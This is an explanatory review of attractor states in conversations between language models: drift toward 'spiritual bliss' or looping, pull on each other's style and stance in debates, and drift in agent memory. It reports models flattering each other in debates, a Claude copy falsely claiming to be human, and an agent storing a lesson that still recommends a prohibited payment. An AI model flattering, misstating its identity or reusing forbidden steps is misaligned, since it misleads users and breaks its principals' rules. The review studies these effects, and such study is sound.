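| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than in the earlier card, where nearly every conversation turned to consciousness, probably because the two figures measure different things. A conversation can discuss consciousness early on and still have gratitude or unity as its main topic. The prompts also differed, with the later experiment using variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table is therefore better for comparing models with one another than for comparing the two cards.

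Performativity here presumably means whether the copies' words are sincere or a performance. One example is a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a blog post written during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One copy wrote that it had no suppressed inner life, and the other called this a "curiously specific denial". The first then wrote that more self-criticism might just be "performing even deeper self-awareness". They said goodbye, exchanged several empty messages, and then remarked that the silence had become part of the loop.

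Mythos Preview seems to have a similar problem with endings. According to *Overview*, another page of the same summary, 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude, whereas earlier models ended in emojis or bliss. Anthropic's behavioural audit also found less spiritual behaviour than in the preceding models, according to *Section 5*. The card also has a subsection on the model's "excessive uncertainty about experiences".

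The looping therefore continued after the spiritual content disappeared. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal experiment with Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, also found that the copies settled into a small set of patterns, including endless goodbyes. Neither side could leave these conversations, and Opus 4 reached the bliss state under the same condition.

### Models from other developers

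The MATS post compared many models from different developers. Each model ran for 30 turns from each of five open-ended openings, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Each model's endpoints were roughly consistent across the openings, but endpoints differed greatly between models. GPT-5.2 designed systems. In one conversation, two copies revised a "Growth Contract", a template for planning career projects, through versions 3 and 3.1. Another model began with a big question, turned it into a governance framework, and then kept refining the procedures.

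Here too, the five invitations are too similar to show forgetting, but the post also includes conversations that started from a specific topic. In one, two copies of GPT-5.2 began with climbing and got stuck on the same topic, repeating a short line about how climbing gyms grade their routes.

A system prompt then banned frameworks, version numbers, decision trees and similar habits. With an open topic, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. With climbing as the topic, three runs stayed on climbing but analysed it the same way, tracing how one slipping foot leads to the next failure. This suggests that copies can stay on a topic while their way of handling it converges, much as the sweetener texts kept their conclusions but not their original level of assertiveness.

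*models have some pretty funny attractor states* should be read with caution because it identifies patterns by reading only a few conversations per model. In the comments, one reader notes that the copies of Opus 4.5 seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AIs from the start, and suspects that their system prompt differed from the stated one. Another reader repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and got ever longer plans for "stakeholder engagement". In a conversation with a mystical persona that the same reader shared, GPT-4o wrote about stillness and sanctuary. The endpoint therefore depends on the partner's character as well as on the model.

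Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked specifically for the bliss state. They ran five dialogues of 60 messages with each of seven models, always starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified the messages in each dialogue into six ordered phases, using a sliding window of 14 messages, and the last two phases counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

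The state is therefore not specific to Anthropic's models, but the method may exaggerate how often it occurs. The six phases describe one path toward bliss, so a conversation that ends in project plans does not clearly fit any of them. The prompt also told each model that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent and asked it to "engage authentically", which encourages talk about the nature of AI.

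This may help explain conflicting reports about Sonnet 4.5. It reached the bliss state in the dialogues of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, but *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* discusses why it resists settling into one register. Sonnet 4 did settle into one, in a conversation with Kimi K2 about "cosmic comedy".

Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that models reach the state from different starting points, but their main dialogues used the same greeting and prompt, so mostly the model varied. They gave questionnaires to two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but did not run dialogues with them.

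*Mapping LLM attractor states*, by Adam Bricknell, uses the word "attractor" in a different sense. Bricknell took 1,000 long conversations between people and chatbots from a public dataset, gave each to DeepSeek v3, and asked the model which part of it felt "most alive right now". The answers fell into five clusters, one of them sensual. About a fifth of the conversations bordered on the pornographic, which probably explains the sensual cluster. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not produce a sensual cluster.

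This experiment has no repeated step, so it can't show that a process approaches a state. Bricknell also found that the conversation helped predict the cluster, with a kappa of 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that the starting text still had an influence. As a commenter noted, a different final question might have produced different clusters, or none.

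### Why these topics

Scott Alexander proposed the best-known explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He compares the conversations to a model repeatedly redrawing its own image of a person. A slight bias toward diversity, almost invisible in one image, eventually produces a caricature. Likewise, if Claude has a slight bias toward consciousness and bliss, a long conversation with itself will amplify that bias. Alexander traces the bias to Claude's character, which he calls "kind of a hippie". In the Asterisk interview, Anthropic's researchers considered this account about right.

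An invented example shows what the amplification requires. Suppose that each message has a 5% chance of turning a conversation to consciousness, and that no message turns it away. After four messages, 19% of conversations are about consciousness, and after sixty, 95% are. Now suppose that each message about consciousness also has a 20% chance of changing the subject. The share levels off at 20%, however long the conversations last. The bias toward consciousness is the same in both cases, so the amplification depends as much on how rarely conversations leave the topic as on the bias.

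Copies of one model may rarely challenge each other because they share the same tendencies and are inclined to agree. Spiritual language may make challenges even rarer. One explanation in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* is that the messages increasingly refer to the conversation itself, grow more confident, and become impossible to contradict. A statement like "all becomes one" contains much less to dispute than a claim about climbing grades.

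Alexander's account predicts that a model's single replies already lean slightly toward its eventual topic, and that a partner who keeps changing the subject will prevent the drift. The account fits the later stages of the drift better than the first, because the opening message in both open-ended examples in Anthropic's card already brings up what it is like to be an AI. Amplification isn't needed to explain a bias that appears in the first message, and the prompt may be responsible for much of that bias.

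Another explanation is that a chat model has to fill in gaps in the character it plays. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has argued that developers never fully specified who the assistant is. The gaps hardly matter when the model has a user and a task, but without either it has to predict what an AI would talk about when left alone, and its training text contains plenty of philosophy and fiction about that.

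If this is right, a clear role or task should reduce the drift, which fits the 13% in Anthropic's tests. In the conversation about the Growth Contract, both copies of GPT-5.2 were waiting for a user. One asked for details about the other's job, and the other answered that it had no job. But the lack of a user can't be the whole cause. When the MATS author had one copy of Grok play a bored office worker, the conversation still drifted from spreadsheets to fantasy football and video games, much of it in capital letters. With Claude in the same role, the conversation ended in hearts and goodbyes.

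In *The assistant axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, as the models played many characters. The main direction of variation, the Assistant Axis, reflects how close a model is to its default assistant character. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that models can also drift from the default character during a conversation.

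This account predicts that activations move away from the assistant end before the wording turns spiritual, and that holding them in place prevents that change. It also predicts that GPT-5.2 stays near the assistant end while it drafts plans, since that is typical assistant work. If it does, drift along the axis explains the bliss state but not attractors in general. Lopez-Sola and colleagues didn't test these predictions, because they tracked embeddings of the finished messages, not activations. Qwen3 235B would be a good model to test, since it reached the bliss state and its weights are public.

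The three accounts are compatible. An underspecified character could be the source of the bias, agreement between copies could amplify it, and movement along the axis could be how the change appears inside the model. Some predictions don't help us choose between them. For example, *The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum* predicts that the next word becomes steadily easier to guess as a conversation goes on. That would also happen when two copies repeat a line about climbing gyms, so it does little to explain why Claude ends up with spirituality in particular.

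The MATS author's fourth hypothesis was that long self-play pushes models back toward the behaviour of a base model, before fine-tuning. To test this, the author ran the same openings on OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes versions from different points in training. At one stage of training on example answers, every conversation ended up repeating two messages word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. Later in that phase, four of five conversations had turned into sparse meditative lines such as "Just being. Together."

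The meditative endings became more common as training took the model further from its base version, which counts against the idea, at least for this kind of ending. It also shows that such endings can appear in a model that wasn't given Claude's character. But with five conversations per version, the pattern could easily be noise, and the final OLMo models had no clear attractor.

### What the conversations can't show about experience

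Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations and asked for an interpretation. The model described the conversations as positive, joyous states, on the condition that some form of experience was present. This is weak evidence that it has experiences, because each of the explanations above would produce the same joyful words either way. Anthropic says it trained its models for helpful interactions, not for accurate reports of internal states, and urges "extreme caution" about the findings.

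The endpoint also doesn't show what a model prefers. A model could describe a state as joyful without having steered toward it, and it might describe many other states that way. Small habits can lead to an outcome that nobody would choose on reflection. One commenter on the MATS post compares the drift to eating a whole bowl of crisps, one at a time, when you are already full. Whether a model stops when it has the option is slightly better evidence of its preferences, and Opus 4, given that option, left before the bliss began.

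What a model claims about consciousness also depends heavily on the preceding text. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Opus 4 for the system card, found that simple changes in the prompt could make the model either insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a questionnaire, the models agreed more often that nature is conscious if their context contained a finished dialogue.

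After the dialogues, most of the models with room to improve also gave safe answers to harmful requests noticeably more often, and the gain was larger after dialogues that had reached the bliss state. But those dialogues came mainly from different models than the rest did, and a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the gain.

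A model's account of a conversation can even be wrong about who took part. At the end of one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one copy said it had been a human all along. The MATS author pasted the transcript into a new session and asked whether this was true, and the model said yes. When told to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, the model said it was Claude.

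## How different models pull each other's style and stance

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a conversation in which a Claude Sonnet model and Grok, given no task, invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then warned that they were stuck in a pattern, Grok agreed, and they ended by sending a wave emoji back and forth. We can't tell from one conversation how much each model changed the other.

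Ko and Geiping measured this influence by comparing debates between different models (mixed-play) with debates between copies of one model (self-play). Self-play shows where a model ends up when its partner has the same habits. If it ends up somewhere else when debating a different model, that partner may be responsible.

### The debates

The 20 topics came from ProCon.org and included the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO. Each model was told in its system prompt that it "intrinsically" believed a statement, which supported the proposal for one model and opposed it for the other. A neutral message opened each 20-turn debate. Both models kept their instructions throughout and could see the whole conversation.

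Ko and Geiping ran all 15 pairings of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1, Nemotron and Qwen 3.5. A seventh model, GPT-4.1 nano, debated only GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of its cost.

### Where each model ends up with itself

The researchers turned every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic. This removes the similarity that comes from the topic itself, such as the mentions of animals in replies about zoos. The researchers then compared the last replies, which they call endpoints.

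In self-play, the models' replies began close together and moved apart over the debate, with each model's replies moving toward their own region. The same happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned sides don't explain it. Some debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in similar regions.

To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score for each model A:

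separation(A) = average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model / average squared distance from A's endpoints to their own centre

Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. However, the score can't fall below 1, because the numerator equals the denominator plus the average squared distance from the other model's endpoints to model A's centre, which is never negative. Two models whose endpoints had the same distribution would score 2.

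Nemotron, Grok, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all scored below 2. Each had widely scattered endpoints, and its nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were tightly packed. On average, Gemini's endpoints were closer to the centre of Nemotron's region than Nemotron's own endpoints were.

Better evidence comes from the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each endpoint's distance to endpoints from the same model with its distance to those from the nearest other model. The researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and got a score of 0.066, higher than expected from randomly assigned model labels. The regions therefore differ but overlap a great deal.

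Ko and Geiping's conference abstract describes the endpoints as specific to each model rather than to the topic. The silhouette score for endpoints grouped by topic was slightly negative, but the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages, so the score doesn't show that the endpoints were unrelated to their topics. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics became more spread out over the debate. The spread grew by about 50% for Claude Haiku and shrank by 40% for Gemini Flash.

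### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. In self-play, model A ends at sA = (0, 0) and model B ends at sB = (10, 0). In mixed play, where they debate each other, A ends at mA = (4, 4) and B ends at mB = (4, −4).

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | 1 − ‖mA − mB‖ / ‖sA − sB‖ | 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 |
| Pull of A toward B | (mA − sA) · (sB − sA) / ‖sB − sA‖² | 40/100 = 0.4 |
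| Pull of B toward A | (mB − sB) · (sA − sB) / ‖sA − sB‖² | 60/100 = 0.6 |
| Off-axis drift of A | ‖(mA − sA) − pull × (sB − sA)‖ / ‖sB − sA‖ | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The double bars mean length, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Contraction is the share of the original gap that closes. Pull is how far a model moves along the straight line toward its partner's self-play endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Off-axis drift is the model's distance from that line, divided by the line's length.

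Here B moves 0.2 further toward A than A moves toward B, so A is the dominant partner. Their pulls add up to 1, so they are level with each other along the line. But they have closed only a fifth of the gap, because they also moved off the line in opposite directions.

### Pull, drift and chance

Contraction averaged 23.6% across the real debates. It was 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly negative between Grok and Gemini Flash, which ended a little further apart than in self-play. Off-axis drift was around 0.8 for every model.

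This drift rules out simple averaging, because any weighted average of the two self-play endpoints lies on the line between them and has a drift of 0. A drift of 0.8 means that the final reply is almost as far from that line as the endpoints are from each other. But it doesn't show that two models create a new style together, because debates on different topics also end in different places. To estimate how much drift topic differences cause, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with one from the same model's self-play on another topic. The drift was 0.752, compared with 0.817 for the actual mixed-play endpoints.

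Chance can also produce a pull toward the partner. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random points from one cloud tend to be about equally far apart, so any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. If two corners are self-play endpoints and the third is a mixed-play endpoint, the third lies directly above the midpoint of the side joining the other two, which gives a pull of 0.5. Its height above that side is 0.87 times the side's length, which gives a drift of 0.87. Two models with no influence on each other and no style of their own would therefore produce figures close to the observed averages, roughly 0.46 for pull and 0.82 for drift.

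Some of the average pull is probably real, because the models' typical endpoints differ, which lowers the pull that chance would produce. Analysing a second set of self-play debates as if they were mixed-play would show how much is real. Until then, the differences between models are more informative than the average. But chance also makes a model look more malleable if its endpoints vary more, since an unusual endpoint leaves more room to move back toward the middle.

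| Model | Pull toward partner | Spread of its self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 |

GPT-4.1 nano was pulled the most, but it also had the largest spread and was paired with only one other model, so it is too early to call it especially malleable. The evidence is clearer for Claude Haiku, which moved least although its endpoints varied quite a lot, and for Gemini Flash, which moved a long way although its endpoints hardly varied.

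Haiku was also the dominant partner against Nemotron, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Grok, by 0.26 to 0.54. It had no clear advantage against Qwen. The dominant partner is less certain in other pairs. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before comparing them, the dominant partner changed in 7 of 17 comparisons.

Contraction may reflect shared content rather than shared style, because two replies from the same conversation tend to cover the same points. If a debate about school uniforms turns to cost, both final replies may mention cost, while the two self-play debates may have ended on other points. Researchers could avoid this by comparing A's final reply in one debate with B's final reply in another debate between the same two models. A different embedding model gave a similar pattern of contraction across pairs, but it would pick up shared content too.

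### Habits that spread to the partner

To find out what the movement consists of, Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and metacommentary (comments on the conversation itself). In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest on metacommentary, with 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Qwen with 0.12. This fits the open-ended conversations, where Haiku's most common topic was the conversation itself.

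Haiku's partners picked up its habit of metacommentary, scoring 0.15 higher on average than they did in self-play, and the difference grew over the debate. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku wrote that the two models had moved from debating to solving problems together, and asked whether they had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to discuss the exchange in the same way.

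Models scored higher for flattery when paired with certain other models than in self-play. The increase was 0.12 with Gemini Flash Lite, 0.10 with Qwen and 0.08 with GPT-4o mini. When Gemini and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they ended up thanking and praising each other in nearly the same words each time.

These scores come from a single judge, and another judge might count different things as flattery. A constant bias would largely cancel out when comparing self-play with mixed-play, because the same judge scored both. Some changes also take little judgment to detect. In examples from particular pairs, Haiku's partners used more bold type and mentioned being an AI more often.

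It's hard to tell a transferred habit from an ordinary answer. If one model asks whether the debate has become too comfortable, a sensible reply has to discuss the debate. Replacing Haiku with another partner halfway through would help distinguish the two. If Gemini kept commenting on the conversation without Haiku there to prompt it, the habit would have transferred.

The debates also became friendlier, whichever models took part. On average, the agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. The trait comparisons subtract self-play scores partly to separate a partner's influence from this general trend.

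### Stance follows no single pattern

After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements favoured the proposal and half opposed it. The model had the full conversation in its context when it answered.

Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support, with Grok staying supportive and Claude Haiku slightly below neutral. In mixed-play with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften toward neutral in both roles. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal came to support it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout, but this may partly reflect its own leaning, since it also favoured the proposals without an assigned side.

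Stance and style can change separately. Ko and Geiping note that in some of Grok's debates with other models, the two models' messages became more alike in embedding space while their stated positions stayed apart.

A model's self-reported stance can reflect its role instructions as much as the effect of the arguments, because the system prompt still tells it what it believes. Ko and Geiping also asked the models how correct each statement was, judging from the conversation so far, and got very similar answers. This suggests that the questionnaire's wording matters little, but the role instructions were present both times.

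In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite debate the causes of climate change, assigning a stance to only one side. Copies of the same model narrowed their differences on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the two models, while different models moved further apart. Explicitly telling a model to persuade did not reliably increase its influence. The study measured what models reported separately from how they behaved in the conversation, and found that the two measures captured different aspects of opinion change.

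### Are 20 turns enough?

The debates may have stopped before reaching a long-run state, since their distance from the opening message was still growing in the last turns. The wording had settled for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, with the overlap between successive turns levelling off at 0.67 to 0.85 (1 means identical word sequences). It had not settled for Grok and Claude, where the overlap reached only about 0.2.

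The endpoints are better treated as positions after 20 turns than as attractors, at least for the models that were still changing. With another hundred turns, Haiku's partners might have kept moving toward it, which would make its influence stronger than these results suggest. They might also have returned to their own habits once the arguments ran out.

### Does the starting opinion still matter?

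Ko and Geiping used one pair of assigned sides per topic, so their debates can't show whether different starting opinions lead to the same final one. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) varied the starting opinions in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They gave two copies of a model every combination of five opinions on each of twelve topics, from climate change to pizza, and ran 25 five-round discussions for each combination. To measure opinions, they asked the model questions that were kept out of the conversation and used the probabilities it assigned to the five possible answers.

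The pairs usually moved toward an opinion specific to the topic, mostly in the first round. This opinion, the attractor, was often close to the one the model gave when nobody had assigned it an opinion. On topics with a scientific consensus the attractor was near that consensus, and on matters of taste it was closer to neutral. Fine-tuning Mixtral on messages with a particular view of climate change moved its attractor toward that view. Of the six models, only Grok had copies that stayed about as far apart as they had started.

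A questionnaire can create such an attractor by itself. When Brockers and colleagues reversed the wording of a statement, some models tended to agree with the reversed version too. Ko and Geiping's mix of supporting and opposing statements should reduce this problem.

Opinions that stop moving may still depend on where they started. Brockers and colleagues found that both the influence of the other speaker and the model's own biases faded within a few rounds. As an invented example, suppose that a model moves half of the way to its attractor in the first round, a quarter of the remaining distance in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The share of the initial distance that remains is

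1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

The opinion settles, but 29% of the initial difference never disappears. With a constant pull of one half per round, only 3% would remain after five rounds. Small changes between rounds are therefore poor evidence that the starting difference no longer affects a conversation.

In the DeGroot model, a standard model of opinion change, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them. The group reaches a consensus that is a weighted average of its starting opinions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that larger groups of language models also typically reached a consensus, with disagreement shrinking exponentially. However, the final opinion depended little on the starting opinions and strongly on the subject and the models' biases. These groups showed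 both concentration and forgetting, at least in the sentiment scores used to measure opinions.

A group can also settle on a wrong opinion. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents with eight models. With four of the models, the populations confidently adopted false claims, and how well connected the agents were did not explain the outcome.

Groups that mix models are harder to interpret. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five different models discussed a topic for 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3 kept little of its initial stance, while Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large often carried influence between the extremes. But each model began with a different opinion, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large began with neutral or moderate ones, so their influence could have come from their starting opinions instead of from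 the models. Rotating the starting opinions among the five models would separate these two explanations.

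## Agent memory as a rewriting loop with new input

An agent that rewrites its notes acts between rewrites, unlike a model in a transmission chain, and the results of its actions can correct the notes. How much they do so depends on how the agent stores what it learns and on how much of its experience is independent of what it has already written.

### One session

Suppose a coding agent's notes describe the test server as unreliable. The agent reads the notes, avoids the server, completes its task another way, and sees that the program works. It then rewrites the notes, perhaps adding that avoiding the server saves time. The next session starts from the new version.

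*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts this loop into two equations. In words:

action = Policy(input, what the agent reads from memory, goals)

new memory = Update(old memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The old notes therefore affect the new ones in two ways. The agent writes the new notes by updating the old ones, and the old notes influence its action, which determines what feedback there is to record. The coding agent has learned nothing about the server because it never used the server.

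In these equations, goals are an input separate from memory. Developers often supply them in a system prompt, which has the same wording in every session. But if an agent writes a goal into its own notes, the update can change it along with everything else there.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) splits the update into two operations. Formation turns the events of a session into candidate memories, and evolution combines these with existing memories, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. Evolution can produce a chain of rewrites because it can rewrite the same memory after every session, whereas formation rewrites each event once.

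### Rewriting, appending and retrieving

Some agents rewrite their notes in place, replacing the whole page with a new version. Others append, adding entries without changing the old ones. As its store of notes grows, an agent using either method may also retrieve, reading only the entries that match its current task.

| Design | What happens to the first entry | Is it a transmission chain? |
|---|---|---|
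| Rewriting in place | Only what each new version keeps survives | Yes, with new input at every step |
| Appending | It stays word for word, among more and more others | No |
| Retrieving selected entries | It has no effect until a search returns it | Only if the agent replaces what it retrieves with a rewritten version |

Rewriting a page can permanently remove a detail, but an agent can retrieve a stored entry word for word when a similar task comes up, even if the entry has had no influence for fifty sessions.

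Real systems mix the designs. With Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, agents add to a memory store as they work. A separate job then reads that store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. Each job is one step of rewriting with new input. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

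In a store that only grows, an entry loses influence by dilution. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, write the expected change in the share f of false entries as

change in f ≈ (γ(f) − f) / n

where n is the number of entries and γ(f) is the probability that the agent's next entry is false. Because n keeps growing, early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Take a store that grows from 10 entries to 160, 15 of which somebody has verified. By the formulas in the paper, those 15 entries cut the false share by 60% if they come first and by about 9% if they come last, leaving aside what the agent writes in the other sessions.

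### A simple model of notes with new evidence

The following model is illustrative. Its weights are invented, and it describes notes that an agent rewrites in place. Let x(t) be a measured property of the notes after session t, such as how assertive they sound on a scale from 0 to 10. Then

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + b × d + c × e, with a + b + c = 1

Here d is the model's default, the value its rewrites approach when nothing new comes in, and e is the value that the new evidence supports. The weights say how much each rewrite takes from the old notes, the default and the evidence. The value that a session leaves unchanged is then

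limit = (b × d + c × e) / (b + c)

Suppose the default is 4.4, roughly where the assertiveness of the sweetener texts settled in the chains of Ghafouri and Ferrara, and the evidence supports a value of 8. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, which leaves a = 0.7, the limit is 6.8, compared with 4.4 without new evidence. The notes settle closer to the evidence than to the default, but they never reach 8, however many sessions confirm it.

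The limit doesn't depend on the starting value. Each session keeps 70% of the distance to the limit, so less than 3% remains after ten sessions. The first entry can dominate the notes for a while, but the agent eventually forgets it.

The same logic applies to beliefs that are either right or wrong. In the model of *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), each generation observes the world and then passes on its beliefs through a channel that loses information. Suppose that observation corrects 30% of wrong beliefs, and that the handover then flips 10% of all beliefs, whether right or wrong. Whatever the first generation believed, about 23% of beliefs are wrong after each handover in the long run, compared with 50% without observation.

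Real evidence also changes with the work. When e differs from session to session, the notes follow a weighted average of past evidence, in which each session counts 30% less than the one after it. Two agents with different work will then have different notes even though their initial notes no longer affect either one, so forgetting can occur without concentration.

The default can also change, because an agent may keep its notes when its model is replaced. The Bayesian analysis that Zhu and Griffiths build on assumes that all learners share the same prior. If a new model had a default of 6 instead of 4.4, the limit would rise from 6.8 to 7.3. The old model's influence on the notes would fade at the same rate as the first entry's.

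### When the evidence echoes the notes

So far, e has come from outside the loop, but much of what an agent records comes from inside it. The coding agent has many successful sessions in which it didn't use the test server, but those sessions would have succeeded even if the server worked perfectly.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer route by which a mistaken rule can enter memory again, called error reproduction. The rule influences what the agent does, and the log records those actions. When the agent later looks for lessons in the log, it may infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the actions it led to are still in the log.

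An agent can treat evidence against a belief as support for it. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a task prohibits paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. When the system rejects such a payment, the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The stored lesson therefore still recommends the prohibited payment. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap.

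Suppose that 80% of the evidence merely echoes the current notes, and only 20% independently supports a value of 8. Replacing e with 0.8 × x + 0.2 × 8 gives

x(t+1) = 0.7x + 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.2 × (0.8x + 1.6) = 0.86x + 0.76

The limit falls from 6.8 to about 5.4 because there is now much less outside evidence to offset the default. The notes also approach this limit more slowly, since each session leaves 86% of the remaining distance instead of 70%. The table compares agents whose notes start at 2 and at 10.

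| Sessions | All evidence independent | 80% of evidence echoes the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
| 5 | 6.0 and 7.3 | 3.8 and 7.6 |
| 10 | 6.7 and 6.9 | 4.7 and 6.4 |
| 30 | 6.8 and 6.8 | 5.4 and 5.5 |

In this model, self-confirming evidence delays forgetting but doesn't entrench the first entry. After five or ten sessions, the echoing agents differ enough from the others that they might seem to have locked in their first impressions, but the difference has almost gone after thirty.

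This remains true if all of the evidence is an echo. Each session then keeps 90% of the distance, and the limit is 4.4. The agent's memory no longer reflects the world, but it settles at the model's default rather than at the first note. The first note lasts forever only if the default has no pull either.

Appending makes the delay much longer. Suppose an agent reads all its entries, and each new entry takes 80% of its value from their average and 20% from outside. When the store has grown from 10 entries to 160, about 58% of the initial difference between two such agents remains. If the agents instead rewrite their memory in place with the same 80/20 mix, almost none of the difference remains after 150 sessions.

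### Going back to the raw log

To limit the errors that build up as agents rewrite their notes, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that agents keep an unalterable raw log and periodically correct the notes against it. They argue that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total can reach T × ε after T rewrites, while corrections every N rewrites keep it to about N × ε. They haven't tested this, and the argument assumes that each correction removes nearly all of the accumulated error.

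The averaging model predicts that if an agent never consults its log, its notes will drift toward the limit and then stop, so the error will level off instead of growing with T. The model also suggests that corrections must be frequent to be useful. If a correction resets the notes to 8 and the limit is 6.8, half of the drift has returned after two sessions and 97% after ten, so notes corrected every ten sessions would be wrong most of the time.

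The log is not fully independent evidence either. It accurately records what the agent did, but Wang, Panaganti and Zhou point out that a mistaken note may have led the agent to do it. The agent can correct a false belief about the test server only by using the server, so a log of a hundred sessions in which it didn't use the server can't help.

### What lasting entrenchment takes

The averaging model assumes that there is only one basin of attraction, that all of the text is rewritten, and that the agent can't change the world. If any of these assumptions fails, the first entry can have a permanent effect.

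*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a memory with a fixed number of slots, whose contents the agent updates or replaces. If a correct slot becomes wrong with a probability of at most γ per update, and a wrong slot becomes correct with a probability of at least λ, then in the long run the share of wrong slots is at most γ / (γ + λ). With γ = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, that limit is 17%, and a wrong slot lasts at most ten updates on average. But these figures require the probability of correction to stay at 0.1 or above even when most of the memory is wrong. An agent that finds the same error in several places may be much less likely to correct it.

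A threshold rule shows what happens then. Let x be the strength of a claim in the notes, from 0 to 1, and let each session change it by

x × (1 − x) × (x − 0.4)

The claim grows when x is above 0.4 and shrinks when it is below. If one agent starts at 0.45 and another at 0.35, they reach 0.99 and 0.02 after fifteen sessions. The threshold turns the small difference between them into nearly the largest possible, whereas averaging would have removed it.

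Chen and colleagues report two-peaked outcomes of this kind in append-only stores. They attribute the peaks to how the agent reads: the more retrieved entries contain a falsehood, the more likely the agent is to repeat it. When they simulated the same store but replaced the model with a coin of fixed bias, many runs ended between the peaks. So an append-only store doesn't produce two basins by itself, and an agent that rewrites its memory in place could have them too. Chance can also push a claim across the threshold, but perhaps too rarely to matter while the agent is in use.

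The averaging does not affect text that the agent copies verbatim. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a store for a whole organization can be read-only, while agents read and write separate stores for each user. An error in the shared store would reach every session unchanged until a person corrected it. The instructions for a dream can also include a request to keep some content the same, but the model may not follow it. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of copying a line exactly, the line would have a 61% chance of surviving fifty rewrites unchanged.

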